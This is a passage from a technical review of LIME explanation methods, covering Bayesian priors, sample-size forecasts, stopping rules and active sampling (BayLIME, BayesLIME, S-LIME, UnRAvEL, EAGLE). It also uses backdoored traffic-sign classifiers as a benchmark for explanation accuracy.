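Using the number of inputs for λ is also questionable. Suppose the importance of income varies between similar applicants with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over more applicants estimates the mean importance more precisely, but a new applicant will still typically differ from that mean by about 0.1. The precision should therefore level off near 1/0.1² = 100, whereas the number of inputs can grow without limit.

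For image classifiers, the priors came from Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to produce a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a prediction. Each superpixel's prior is the average of the heatmap within it, rescaled to match the size of LIME's coefficients. The formula for λ treats each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer as one earlier perturbation and discounts it for its low resolution. Inception V3 has 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 cells for an image of 299 × 299 pixels, so λ is 2,048 × 8/299, or 54.8. Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, so the combined method no longer treats the model purely as a black box.

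The other source was Neural Cleanse, a tool for detecting backdoors. An attacker who plants a backdoor trains a classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Neural Cleanse approximates the trigger by searching for the smallest pattern that has this effect. Zhao and colleagues blurred this pattern into a heatmap so that nearby pixels would also get some prior importance, and they set λ to the number of classes.

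A prior is worth λ/α queries with a weight of 1, although all three rules treat λ itself as the count of earlier data points. The value of α depends on the units of the output. In the loan example, a λ of 100 is worth four queries. If the bank's model returned percentages instead of probabilities, α would fall from 25 to 0.0025, and the same λ would be worth 40,000 queries. BayesLIME avoids this problem because its prior is always worth one query.

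### Effects on agreement and kernel sensitivity

To measure agreement between runs, Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times each and computed Kendall's W, which is 0 when the feature rankings show no agreement and 1 when they are identical. BayLIME without prior knowledge was indistinguishable from LIME, and repeated runs of either method agreed poorly below about 200 perturbations. Priors from similar inputs raised the agreement by an amount that depended on the ratio λ/α. Two versions with a ratio of 20 but different values of λ and α gave practically the same curve, and a ratio of 200 gave more agreement.

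With an informative prior, more queries can at first make the runs agree less. When there are almost no data, the prior determines the ranking, so the runs agree. A few dozen queries add sampling noise, and agreement recovers only once there are enough queries to average it out. As the number of queries grows without limit, every version converges to the same coefficients as LIME, so the prior does not reduce the misfit that remains in that limit.

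To test sensitivity to kernel width, they drew 5,000 random pairs of widths and compared the change in the explanation with the change in width. They used a large sample, such as 1,000 perturbations, to keep sampling noise low. LIME and BayLIME without prior knowledge were again similarly sensitive to the width, and informative priors made the explanations clearly less sensitive.

These improvements follow almost automatically from the weighted sum. Zhao and colleagues kept μ₀ the same in every repeat, and mixing a constant into a noisy estimate makes it vary less, even if the constant is inaccurate. Their μ₀ came from earlier LIME runs, which had their own random perturbations and kernel width. Rebuilding the prior for each repeat or each kernel width would have restored some of the variation.

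### Does the prior make explanations more accurate?

Tests of accuracy, such as deletion and insertion for image explanations, are more informative because a bad prior can fail them. The deletion test removes the most important parts of the image first and records how quickly the predicted class loses probability. The insertion test adds them back in the same order and records how quickly the probability rises. Zhao and colleagues ran both on three ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 images at each of six sample sizes from 50 to 500.

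BayLIME with Grad-CAM priors scored better than LIME and KernelSHAP, though its lead over LIME shrank as the number of queries grew. Grad-CAM by itself did better only when there were fewer perturbations than features. BayLIME's advantage was clearest between about 100 and 400 queries, and running Grad-CAM added negligible time. The gain is probably real, but it concerns the order of the features, and neither test measures the size of a coefficient or the width of its interval.

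Backdoors allow a stricter test, because the experimenter knows which pixels cause the prediction. Zhao and colleagues used 500 attacked images of traffic signs and two networks, one infected with BadNet and the other with TrojanAttack. They measured overlap as the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the total area the two cover. They also measured the average distance from the highlighted patches to the trigger, as a fraction of the image's diagonal.

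| Network and score | Neural Cleanse | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, overlap (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| BadNet, distance (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack, overlap | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack, distance | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME beat LIME in every row. On BadNet it won even though its prior had missed the trigger completely, presumably because the detector's pattern was close enough to the trigger for the blurring to reach it. But the gains in overlap are small, and the averages have no margins of error. The detector alone did best on distance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its search for a minimal pattern, which tends to be very near the trigger but may not overlap it.

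### When the prior is wrong

Zhao and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. If the prior is wrong, BayLIME may give an explanation that is "consistently and robustly bad".

In the loan example, suppose the infinite-sample coefficient for income is 0.50, so the prior estimate of 0.20 is wrong. With λ at 1,000 and 16 queries per run, repeated runs would give estimates around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.012, compared with 0.071 without the prior. The explanations would be six times steadier, but their 95% intervals would almost never contain 0.50. A λ of 1,000 would reduce the typical error only if the prior estimate were within about 0.08 of the infinite-sample coefficient. With a λ of 100, the prior estimate would have to be within about 0.16.

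They reply that a prior is evidence. Nobody can be certain that it is right, since nobody knows the black box's true behaviour, but it is unwise to discard evidence without a good reason. The analyst should leave out any prior or data proven to be untrustworthy. Every Bayesian method depends on good priors, and finding them is a separate engineering problem. They call it cheating to choose a prior because the resulting explanation looks good to people.

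This is a fair defence of using prior evidence, but it doesn't settle how much weight the evidence should get, and a wrong prior does little harm if λ is small. Their rules for λ don't measure how reliable a prior is. The Grad-CAM formula gives a λ of 64 for ResNet-50 and 54.8 for Inception V3, although they found that Grad-CAM performed noticeably worse on ResNet-50. A simple safeguard is to report the data-only estimate next to the combined one. This needs no extra queries, and a large gap between the two shows that the prior strongly affects the result.

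Zhao and colleagues evaluated only BayLIME's coefficients, not the coverage of its intervals, and left the use of the posterior's confidence to future work. This omission matters because BayesLIME's coverage is sensitive to the prior settings even though its prior contains no knowledge about the model.

A narrow posterior is not a reliable sign of a repeatable explanation. Chugh and colleagues varied the precision of EAGLE's zero-centred prior by a factor of 10,000 on four tabular datasets. The posterior narrowed steadily as the precision rose. Agreement between runs improved at first, but at the highest precision it fell on three of the four datasets, because the prior had shrunk the coefficients so much that they barely differed between features.

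### Later informative priors

Later methods mostly still pull an explanation towards a reference, but they no longer give an uncertainty interval. *G–LIME* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) first computes a global explanation of the black box from a whole dataset, such as its training set. It then uses this as the prior for each local explanation and adds a penalty that favours short lists of features. The paper reports more stable and more accurate results than LIME's. A global prior suits typical inputs best. For an unusual input, the model's local behaviour may differ most from its average behaviour, and the prior then pulls the explanation in the wrong direction.

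Benchmarks of BayLIME may not test informative priors. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list the risk of bias from incorrect priors as BayLIME's limitation, but they ran it only with its default zero-centred prior, to keep the comparison fair. Their scores for BayLIME, including those for stability, therefore don't measure the effect of an informative prior, good or bad.

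*MedLIME* (2026) applies the idea to medical images. For each new image, the method finds 300 to 800 similar ones, runs LIME on each with 4,000 masks and combines the resulting maps into a reference map. It then penalises the new explanation for its distance from this map, which has much the same effect as a prior with the map as its mean. The larger the penalty, the more the final explanation resembles the reference map. Running LIME on one image's neighbours takes at least 1.2 million queries. The reported running time of 39 seconds per image, against 24 for LIME, can hardly include these queries, so the neighbours' maps must come from an earlier computation that many images can share.

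On four further datasets (two of chest X-rays, one of endoscopy frames and one of circuit boards), *MedLIME* had the best average score of the ten methods compared. BayLIME, for which no prior setting is given, averaged below plain LIME on all four. MedLIME also changes how LIME masks images and adapts the input to the model, so its higher score can't be attributed to the reference map alone.

The score measures how much the explanation overlaps with the region that annotators marked as abnormal or defective. A prior built from similar cases pulls explanations towards the places where disease usually appears. If a classifier had instead learned to rely on, for example, a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, a faithful explanation would highlight the label and score badly. A strong prior could improve the score by hiding the classifier's reliance on the label.

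## How many perturbations does an interval of a given width need?

An analyst who has no trusted prior estimate can narrow an interval only by running more queries. LIME lets the user set the number of queries, and its default is the same for every input and black box. Slack and colleagues use a short trial run to calculate, for each explanation, how many more queries should bring the intervals to a chosen width. They call this number perturbations-to-go.

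### Deriving perturbations-to-go

The analyst runs S seed queries, fits BayesLIME to them and notes the estimated error variance s² and the mean proximity weight π̄. The number of further queries is

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (H/z)²) − S

Here H is the distance from the centre of the interval to either end, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

The formula comes from the posterior variance of a coefficient, s²Vⱼⱼ. LIME's coin tosses make it possible to predict Vⱼⱼ before running the queries. Each feature is on in about half of the perturbations, and any two features are both on in about a quarter. After N queries, the matrix ZᵀWZ should therefore have entries of about π̄N/2 on its diagonal and π̄N/4 elsewhere. Leaving out the prior's identity matrix, the inverse has diagonal entries

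Vⱼⱼ = 4/(π̄N) · d/(d + 1)

where d is the number of features. Slack and colleagues in effect drop the second factor, so a coefficient's standard deviation is √(4s²/(π̄N)). Setting z times this equal to H and solving for N gives the total number of queries, from which they subtract the S already run.

The printed proof has N + 1 where inverting a d-by-d matrix gives d + 1, so the second factor seems to vanish for large N. Because of this error, the formula overestimates the number of queries needed by only 5% with 20 features, but by 50% with two. If the regression also fits an intercept, the factor disappears and the formula is right for any number of features.

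Slack and colleagues call H the desired width of the interval, but in their formula it is half the width. An analyst who wants an interval of total width H therefore has to enter H/2, which quadruples the total number of queries.

### What precision costs

If 200 seed queries give an s² of 0.02 and a mean weight of 0.5, the intervals extend about 0.055 to either side of the estimates. The table shows how many queries narrower intervals would need and how long those queries would take. The times are based on five queries a second, roughly the speed at which Zhao and colleagues ran LIME on photographs.

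| Half-width H | Total queries | Further queries | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 384 | 184 | 1.3 minutes |
| 0.02 | 1,537 | 1,337 | 5 minutes |
| 0.01 | 6,147 | 5,947 | 20 minutes |
| 0.005 | 24,586 | 24,386 | 82 minutes |

As in the two-feature example, halving the width takes four times as many queries in total. An interval of width 0.02 (±0.01) needs about 5,950 further queries, while one of width 0.04 (±0.02) needs about 1,340.

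With few features, an analyst can compute the infinite-sample coefficients exactly by querying every pattern once. Ten on/off features have only 1,024 patterns, fewer than the 1,537 queries in the second row. This works if the black box is deterministic and switching a feature off always has the same effect, as with greyed-out image patches.

### Where the forecast can go wrong

Slack and colleagues explicitly assume that N is large, that the data outweigh the prior and that ZᵀWZ equals its expected value. A few hundred queries are enough to satisfy the first assumption. The second holds only if π̄N/2 is much larger than 1. In the example, π̄N/2 is 50 after the seed run. With a kernel as narrow as the one Tan and colleagues examined, it can stay far below 1 even after thousands of queries.

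The expected value of ZᵀWZ is correct only if the weights do not depend on which features are on, but proximity weights favour perturbations with most features on. If each missing feature halves the weight, the 4 in the formula should be 4.5, and the analyst needs an eighth more queries. The correction is larger for BayesSHAP if it draws perturbations in proportion to their Shapley weights. These weights favour perturbations with nearly all or nearly no features on, so features tend to be on or off together and their effects are harder to separate. For 20 features, the 4 should be about 6.7.

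A simpler forecast avoids these constants. The analyst divides the half-width of the widest interval after the seed run by H, squares the ratio and multiplies by S. For ±0.02 in the example, this gives 200 × (0.0554/0.02)², or about 1,537 queries in total, as before. The forecast still assumes that later perturbations resemble the seed and that s² stays the same.

The forecast can be wrong because s² changes as queries are added. In the two-feature example from the discussion of BayesLIME, s² was 0.00875 after 100 queries, partly because the prior adds the squared coefficients to it. The formula then forecasts a total of about 1,345 queries for a half-width of 0.01, but the interval reaches that width at about 920 because the prior's contribution fades. The forecast can instead be too low if the seed is small relative to the number of features. For example, 20 coefficients can fit 25 outputs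 closely almost regardless of what the black box does, which makes the residuals small.

### Testing the forecast

Slack and colleagues tested the forecast on 100 MNIST images. For each image, they requested several widths, ran the number of queries the formula gave, and found that the resulting widths agreed well with those requested. They found similar agreement for BayesLIME and BayesSHAP on ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, though over a smaller range of widths because the narrowest intervals would have needed too many queries.

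At the loosest setting, the MNIST images needed between 200 and 5,000 queries each, and at stricter settings between 200 and 20,000. A single default would therefore waste queries on some images and leave others with wide intervals. Since the number of queries grows with the square of the surrogate's typical error, the 25-fold range at the loosest setting corresponds to about a fivefold range in that error.

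The test shows that a seed run can predict the width BayesLIME will later report. It does not measure coverage, since an interval can have the requested width and still miss the infinite-sample coefficient. Uneven weights are one possible cause of such a miss. Suppose there are 20 features, each missing feature halves the weight, and the surrogate's errors are equally large everywhere. A few heavily weighted perturbations then determine most of the fit. The analyst would need about seven times the formula's number of queries to make the coefficients as precise as the interval implies. BayesLIME's error model assumes that this case does not occur.

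### Bounds that hold for every black box

Mathematical guarantees require far more queries than these forecasts. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proves that LIME's image coefficients are, with high probability, within ε of their infinite-sample values once the number of queries is on the order of d⁷/ε² times a factor that grows rapidly as the kernel narrows. For d = 20 superpixels and ε = 0.02, d⁷/ε² alone is about 3 trillion. The paper calls this control "quite poor" when there are too many superpixels or the kernel is too narrow. A bound by Tan and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of features, while Chugh and colleagues' bound for EAGLE grows only linearly.

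All three bounds contain the factor 1/ε², so here too, halving the error takes four times as many queries. The forecast of 1,537 is much smaller partly because it uses the error measured on one black box, while the two LIME bounds hold for every bounded black box. It also concerns the width of a single coefficient's interval, whereas the bounds limit the error of the whole list of coefficients. An analyst can use the bounds to see how the required number of queries grows with the number of features, but not to decide how many queries to run.

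### Measuring the variation directly

Non-Bayesian methods can also provide the forecast. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, use a single run to estimate how much KernelSHAP's results would vary between runs. The algorithm fits a separate regression to each successive batch of m samples. The variance between the batch estimates indicates the variance of an estimate from m samples, and multiplying it by m/n gives the variance for all n samples.

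This scaling assumes that the variance falls in proportion to 1/n. Covert and Lee proved this for a modified, unbiased version of KernelSHAP. For the original version, they found that the variance multiplied by n stayed roughly constant on three datasets.

Their algorithm stops when the largest standard deviation of any feature falls below a chosen share t of the gap between the largest and smallest Shapley values. With t at 0.01 and a gap of 0.5, it stops when every standard deviation is below 0.005, which gives 95% intervals of about ±0.01. The forecast for the total number of samples is

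N = (1/t²) · (largest σⱼ / gap)²

where σⱼ/√n is the standard deviation of feature j's value after n samples.

The batches capture the effect of misfit on the results without requiring the surrogate's errors to be normal or their variance to depend on the weights in a particular way. Unlike H in perturbations-to-go, the threshold t also doesn't depend on the output's units. However, if all features have nearly equal Shapley values, the gap is close to zero and the rule may require an enormous number of samples, even though each value is already precise. The variance estimate also needs enough batches. A run of 1,000 samples with m at 100 has only ten batches, which leaves each standard deviation uncertain by about a quarter.

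Covert and Lee compared their forecasts with the number of samples that repeated runs actually needed. On predictions from a census-income model, the forecasts were too high at first and became more accurate as samples accumulated. They also paired each perturbation with its complement, in which every feature has the opposite setting. This cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about nine on average across four datasets, more than most analysts could save by fine-tuning a stopping rule. *SIM-Shapley* (2025) proves that the variance of a later method, which approximates KernelSHAP iteratively, shrinks geometrically, and proposes using this to decide when to stop.

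### Enough queries to settle the ranking

Many readers care less about the exact coefficients than about which features come first. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, choose the number of queries with this in mind. Their method builds on the lasso step in LIME, which adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with what the surrogate has not yet explained. S-LIME tests whether a fresh set of perturbations would lead to the same choice. If ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ are the average products of the residual with the two best candidates, S-LIME accepts the first candidate when

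ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > z_α · √(2v/n)

Here v is the variance of the difference for a single perturbation, and z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance of a different order. The 2 is there because the current sample and the imagined repeat are both random.

If the difference is too small, S-LIME calculates a new sample size,

n′ = n · (z_α/z_p)²

where z_p corresponds to the p-value of the failed test. With 1,000 perturbations and a p-value of 0.2, for example, n′ is about 3,800. If the p-value is 0.45, the candidates are nearly tied and n′ is about 171,000. Zhou and colleagues therefore set a maximum, such as 10,000. On reaching it, the algorithm runs once more without any tests and returns a list, so a user needs to know whether a ranking passed the tests or merely hit the limit.

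"S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation" used each method 20 times to explain a prediction of a random forest trained on breast-cancer data, then compared the selected features by Jaccard similarity. The average similarity for the single top feature was 0.61 with LIME and 1.0 with S-LIME. For the top five features, it was 0.59 with LIME and 0.85 with S-LIME. The difference was larger for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 600 inputs, where the top-five similarity rose from 0.26 to 1.0 for one patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for another. But LIME always had 1,000 perturbations, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 on the cancer data and 100,000 on the sepsis data, so much of the improvement may come from the extra perturbations. A comparison with LIME at the same average number of perturbations would show how much S-LIME's test contributes.

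Zhou and colleagues describe S-LIME as a non-Bayesian counterpart to the framework of Slack and colleagues, without a prior to choose. BayesLIME's posterior can also be used to rank features. With coin-toss perturbations, the difference between two coefficients has a variance of about 8s²/(π̄N). In the example with an s² of 0.02 and a mean weight of 0.5, the 95% interval for the difference between two coefficients that are 0.05 apart would exclude zero after about 490 queries in total. Their separate intervals would stop overlapping after about 980. An analyst who only needs the order can therefore halve the number of queries by calculating the interval for the difference.

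### Stopping when the interval looks narrow

Checking an interval's width repeatedly and stopping as soon as it reaches the target leaves too many of the explanations that finish early with intervals that understate their uncertainty. This happens because the width depends on s², which is itself an estimate. Runs that happen to underestimate the error get narrow intervals early and stop, while runs that overestimate it continue, and further sampling corrects the estimate.

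Suppose an image classifier returns 0.9 for "dog" when any of five patches is visible, and 0.1 when all five are grey. With coin-toss perturbations and equal weights, each patch has an infinite-sample coefficient of 0.05. All five patches are off in only one perturbation in 32, so the output never changes in about 20% of runs with 50 queries. In those runs the surrogate fits perfectly, and if the analyst centres the outputs as in the two-feature example, every coefficient is zero with an interval of almost zero width. An analyst who wants a half-width of 0.05 would then stop sampling.

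The true error variance in this example is about 0.016, which requires about 100 queries in total. If every run used 100, only 4% would miss the pattern and end with this empty explanation. Checking at 50 and stopping when the interval is narrow raises that share to 20%.

Bayesian updating doesn't remove the problem of stopping when the interval looks narrow. Given the same data, the posterior is the same whether the analyst had planned 50 queries or stopped at 50 because the interval looked narrow. That is an advantage if the prior and the error model are right. But BayesLIME's prior on σ² carries almost no information, so after 50 identical outputs the posterior implies near certainty that the surrogate makes no errors.

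Perturbations-to-go checks the data only once if the analyst calculates G once and then runs all G perturbations. That check can still fail, because a seed run that misses the rare pattern gives a negative G. Covert and Lee's algorithm checks for convergence after every draw, which creates more opportunities for the run to end early by chance, although requiring every feature to pass makes this less likely. S-LIME has the same weakness because it tests again after each increase in sample size.

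Requiring a minimum number of queries, well above the number of features, prevents the worst early stops. An analyst can also use the seed run only for planning and calculate the final interval from new queries, so that a seed run that fits well by chance cannot narrow the interval. In the example with 1,537 queries, setting aside the 200 seed queries would increase the number of queries by 13%.

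## Which perturbations should be queried next?

The precision of an explanation depends on which perturbations are queried as well as how many. LIME chooses them at random, which can produce near-duplicates or, in a small sample, leave one feature switched on in most of the perturbations. In active learning, the algorithm chooses its own data. It scores many candidate queries with a formula that is quick to compute, called the acquisition rule, and runs only the ones that score well. Active learning is usually applied to industrial experiments that take days and cost thousands of dollars each.

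MacKay (1992), in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection*, proposed scoring each candidate query by how much information its answer is expected to provide. This expected information gain is the entropy of the current posterior minus the average entropy of the posterior after the answer arrives. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a distribution. For a normal distribution, it is half the logarithm of the covariance matrix's determinant, plus a constant.

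MacKay derived three criteria for choosing the next query by the information it is expected to provide. They differ in what that information is about. All three assume that one of the hypotheses is true, "which may prove to be their main weakness". A linear surrogate violates this assumption whenever it misfits the model it is meant to explain.

### Focused sampling

Slack and colleagues built active learning into BayesLIME under the name focused sampling. They score a perturbation by its predictive variance, the variance of the distribution that BayesLIME assigns to the output before seeing it. The algorithm is:

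1. Query S random perturbations and fit BayesLIME.
2. Generate A candidate perturbations without querying them.
3. Compute each candidate's predictive variance, (zᵀVz + 1)s² · n/(n − 2).
4. Give each candidate a selection probability proportional to exp(variance/τ). This is the softmax function, and τ is its temperature.
5. Draw B candidates with these probabilities, query them, refit BayesLIME and return to step 2.

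At a low temperature, the algorithm picks almost only the top candidates, while at a high one it picks almost at random. Whether a temperature is low depends on the units of the black box's output. Suppose a surrogate has 20 on/off features and no intercept, s² is 0.02, and 200 coin-toss queries have a weight of 0.5 each. Then zᵀVz is about 0.20 for a perturbation with half its features on and 0.04 for the unaltered input, so their predictive variances differ by about 0.003. At a temperature of 1, the algorithm picks the two with practically equal probability. At 0.001, it picks the half-on perturbation about 25 times as often as the unaltered input. If the black box returned percentages, the variances would be 10,000 times larger, and the algorithm would almost always select the top candidate at a temperature of 1.

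At a fixed temperature, the preference also weakens as queries accumulate, so focused sampling gradually approaches random sampling. After ten times as many queries, zᵀVz is about ten times smaller for every candidate, and the ratio of 25 falls to about 1.4.

Slack and colleagues tested focused sampling on 100 ImageNet photographs of French bulldogs, with batches of 50 and up to 2,000 queries per photograph. They measured how well the surrogate fits by the density of the error at zero. This measure levelled off within a couple of hundred queries with focused sampling, but took more than 1,000 with random sampling. Focused sampling also took less time, because querying the image classifier took longer than scoring the candidate perturbations.

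That score is a poor measure here because it rises when the average proximity weight falls, even if the surrogate fits no better. Focused sampling can lower the average weight because its formula for predictive variance includes the weights of perturbations already queried but not the candidate's own weight. Distant perturbations have had little influence on the fit so far, so they tend to have a high zᵀVz. Correcting the predictive variance for the candidate's weight would make this problem worse, because the highest variances would then go to perturbations that the regression gives little weight.

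### UnRAvEL

*Select Wisely and Explain* (Saini and Prasad, 2022) replaces the linear surrogate with a Gaussian process for the sampling step. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel, which is unrelated to LIME's, specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. The correlation usually decreases as the inputs get further apart. After some queries, the process gives a mean and a standard deviation for the output at any other input. The standard deviation is close to zero at inputs already queried and grows with the distance from them.

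Choosing the input with the largest standard deviation would spread the queries over the whole search region. Saini and Prasad wanted them near the explained input x₀, so their method, UnRAvEL, picks the x that maximises

σₙ(x) − ‖x − x₀ − σ̄ε/log n‖

Here σₙ(x) is the standard deviation after n queries, σ̄ is the average spread of the features in the training data, and ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The second term pulls the query towards a random point near x₀, and that point moves closer to x₀ as n grows. UnRAvEL starts with only the explained input, searches within one standard deviation of it on each feature, and refits the process after each query.

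The formula subtracts a distance between inputs from a standard deviation of outputs, so the balance between the two terms depends on their units. If σₙ rises by less than one unit per unit of distance everywhere, the maximum is at the random point. The uncertainty then has no effect on the choice, and UnRAvEL reduces to random sampling in a shrinking neighbourhood.

As more points are queried, σₙ falls and the new points cluster around x₀. Saini and Prasad regard this as convergence to a local explanation. Chugh and colleagues object that repeatedly selecting points close to the input can bias the sample. Querying the same point again also adds no information if the black box is deterministic.

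A Gaussian process has no coefficients to use as feature importances. One option is to read importance from the kernel, which can have a separate length scale for each feature. A short length scale means the output changes quickly along that feature, but it doesn't show whether the output rises or falls. The other option is to fit LIME's sparse linear model to the inputs that UnRAvEL selected.

Saini and Prasad compared heatmaps for a few ImageNet photographs, each divided into 50 patches. They judged UnRAvEL's maps after 100 queries to be consistent with LIME's after 10,000. They also proved a bound on how much UnRAvEL's regret can differ from that of a rule that searches globally. Regret, a concept from optimisation, measures how far the output at a queried point is from the function's minimum. The theorem doesn't limit the error of the feature importances, because an explanation isn't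 a search for the minimum.

### EAGLE

EAGLE, the method of Chugh and colleagues, returns to BayesLIME's linear surrogate and applies the information-gain criterion to it. The rule follows in a few steps. For a given σ², the posterior of the coefficients is normal with covariance σ²V. Querying a perturbation z with weight π(z) changes the inverse of V to

V⁻¹ + π(z) zzᵀ

A standard identity, the matrix determinant lemma, gives the determinant of this sum as |V⁻¹| · (1 + π(z) zᵀVz). The determinant of V therefore shrinks by the factor 1 + π(z) zᵀVz. Since entropy is half the log determinant plus a constant, the information gain is

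½ log(1 + π(z) zᵀVz)

Because the logarithm is increasing, the candidate with the largest gain is the one that maximizes π(z) zᵀVz, which is EAGLE's acquisition rule. The noise variance σ² cancels out. If σ² is unknown, the information gained about the coefficients and σ² together differs from this gain only by a constant, so the ranking is the same.

In the two-feature example with centred coding and weights of 1, V starts as the identity matrix and zᵀVz is 0.5 for all four patterns. The first query gains ½ log 1.5, or 0.20. After 25 queries of each pattern, zᵀVz is 0.5/26 and another query gains less than 0.01. All four patterns still tie, so the rule doesn't determine which to query next when the sample is balanced.

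Unlike focused sampling, EAGLE multiplies each candidate's score by its weight and takes the top B candidates instead of drawing at random. To see the effect of the weight, suppose that features vary continuously, z is measured from the explained input, and the surrogate is equally uncertain in every direction. Then zᵀVz grows with the square of the distance r, so focused sampling gives the highest score to the most distant candidate. EAGLE's score is proportional to r² · exp(−r²/h²), which peaks one kernel width away, at r = h.

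Chugh and colleagues started with 10 random queries and added 10 at a time, up to 500, from pools of 1,000 candidates. An earlier version, *Stable and Uncertainty-Aware Local Post-hoc Explanations Using Active Learning*, tested two acquisition rules, expected information gain and Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). BALD selects inputs on which plausible surrogates disagree. For an exact Bayesian linear regression, both rules compute the same quantity, the mutual information between the coefficients and the answer to the query. Yet expected information gain produced more repeatable explanations on two of the datasets, and BALD did on two others. The difference must come from approximations in the implementation or from chance.

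### Choosing without looking at the answers

Since V doesn't depend on the black box's answers, EAGLE's ranking of candidates depends only on geometry, meaning which perturbations earlier queries have covered and how close each candidate is to the explained input. Given the same candidate pools, EAGLE would send the same queries to any black box. Focused sampling also ranks candidates only by geometry. The answers affect its predictive variance through s², but s² is the same for every candidate, so it can change how strongly the selection favors top-ranked candidates without changing their order.

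UnRAvEL is a partial exception. The standard deviation of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel also doesn't depend on the black box's outputs, but UnRAvEL refits the length scales to the data, so the outputs can affect which points have high uncertainty.

A rule that doesn't use the model's outputs can't direct queries to the places where the surrogate fits badly. In the earlier example, an image classifier returned 0.9 for "dog" unless all five patches were grey. If the first queries miss that one pattern, the outputs are constant, and nothing in them directs either linear rule towards the exception. If the features are zeros and ones without an intercept, the missing pattern is a row of zeros, so its zᵀVz is exactly zero and EAGLE always ranks it last.

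Choosing queries by geometry, without using the answers, has advantages too. If the linear model with random errors were right, this would not distort the posterior, whereas choosing queries by their answers could give misleading results if the procedure ignored how they were chosen. An analyst can also plan all the queries in advance and run them in parallel.

It would also improve EAGLE's batches. The algorithm scores 1,000 candidates with the same V and takes the best ten, which may be near-duplicates of one another. A better procedure updates V after each pick:

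V ← V − π(z) Vz zᵀV / (1 + π(z) zᵀVz)

This update needs no query, so the second pick can already take the first into account.

An analyst who cares about only one feature, such as a loan applicant's income, could also use the update formula to choose the query that most reduces the variance of that feature's coefficient. A query z lowers this variance, Vⱼⱼ, by π(z)(Vz)ⱼ² / (1 + π(z) zᵀVz), where (Vz)ⱼ is the j-th entry of Vz. EAGLE instead reduces the joint uncertainty of all the coefficients, including those the analyst doesn't need. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, by Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, points out that maximising information about a model's parameters can similarly favour data of little relevance to its predictions, and proposes measuring the information gained about the predictions instead.

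### Selection changes the coefficients

An acquisition rule changes the sampling scheme, so it can change the coefficients that the surrogate would reach with infinitely many samples. When a linear surrogate does not fit the black-box model exactly, querying some perturbations more often pulls the fitted line towards them.

The two-feature black box shows the size of the effect. It returns 0.1 with both features off, 0.4 with only the first on, 0.3 with only the second on and 0.9 with both on. Suppose the explained input has both on, each feature that is off halves the proximity weight, and the surrogate has an intercept. The table gives the results of three sampling methods after very many queries. The results for focused sampling assume the temperature stays low enough that the method always picks the top candidate. The last column gives the number of queries each method needs to reach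 the same determinant of V, relative to the number needed with coin tosses.

| Sampling | Neither on | Only the first / only the second | Both on | First feature's coefficient | Relative queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 25% | 25% / 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Focused | 44% | 22% / 22% | 11% | 0.45 | 1.17 |
| EAGLE | 9% | 30% / 30% | 32% | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Focused sampling queries each pattern in inverse proportion to its weight. This cancels the proximity weights, so the result is 0.45, as in the earlier example where all the weights were 1. Most of its queries also go to perturbations that have little weight, so it needs more queries than coin tosses do. EAGLE concentrates on nearby perturbations and gets 0.55.

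Switching off the first feature lowers the black box's output by 0.6 when the second is on. EAGLE's 0.55 is the closest of the three values to that, so it is no worse as a description of the black box. But it estimates a different quantity from LIME's value. With enough queries, EAGLE's interval would narrow around 0.55 and exclude the 0.50 that LIME approaches with the same kernel. Someone who chose the kernel to define the neighbourhood would unknowingly be using a narrower one.

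Burger's comparison of sampling schemes suggests that checking the surrogate's fit would not reveal such a shift. Resampling complete records from the local pool and shuffling all of that pool's columns produced surrogates that predicted the black box about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.0064 and 0.0066 on nearby real records. Yet shuffling moved the coefficients about three times as far as an ordinary redraw. Burger tested no acquisition rules, but the mechanism is the same, since linear models with different coefficients can fit a curved function equally well.

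Slack and colleagues tested focused sampling directly. They took LIME's coefficients from 10,000 random perturbations as the truth and measured the L1 distance to them, the sum of the absolute differences over all features. On ImageNet photographs, focused sampling came within 0.1 after 300 queries, while random sampling took more than 450. After about 1,000 queries, the distance was around 0.06. They concluded that focused sampling causes no bias in practice.

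The measured distances support this for those photographs. If the distance were pure sampling noise, it would shrink with the square root of the number of queries, from 0.1 at 300 queries to about 0.055 at 1,000. The observed distance at 1,000 is 0.06, which leaves little room for bias. Spread over the 20 patches in each photograph, that distance averages 0.003 per coefficient, far less than the 0.05 shift in the two-feature example.

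This result may not hold for EAGLE. The bias of focused sampling depends on the temperature and should fade as the selection becomes random again, which may be why the test found so little. EAGLE always takes the top candidates, however many queries it has made, so its preference for them doesn't fade. To test EAGLE the same way, one could compare its coefficients after several thousand queries with those from random sampling under the same kernel. If the distance between the two sets of coefficients stopped shrinking as queries were added, that would be a sign of a shift.

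An analyst can correct the shift for focused sampling, because the algorithm computes each candidate's selection probability. Dividing each perturbation's weight by the ratio of that probability to its probability under a random draw from the pool restores LIME's target. In the example, this would bring 0.45 back to 0.50. The corrected weights are more uneven, so some of the precision gained by focused sampling is lost. The correction fails for EAGLE's top-B selection, because candidates outside the top B have no chance of selection.

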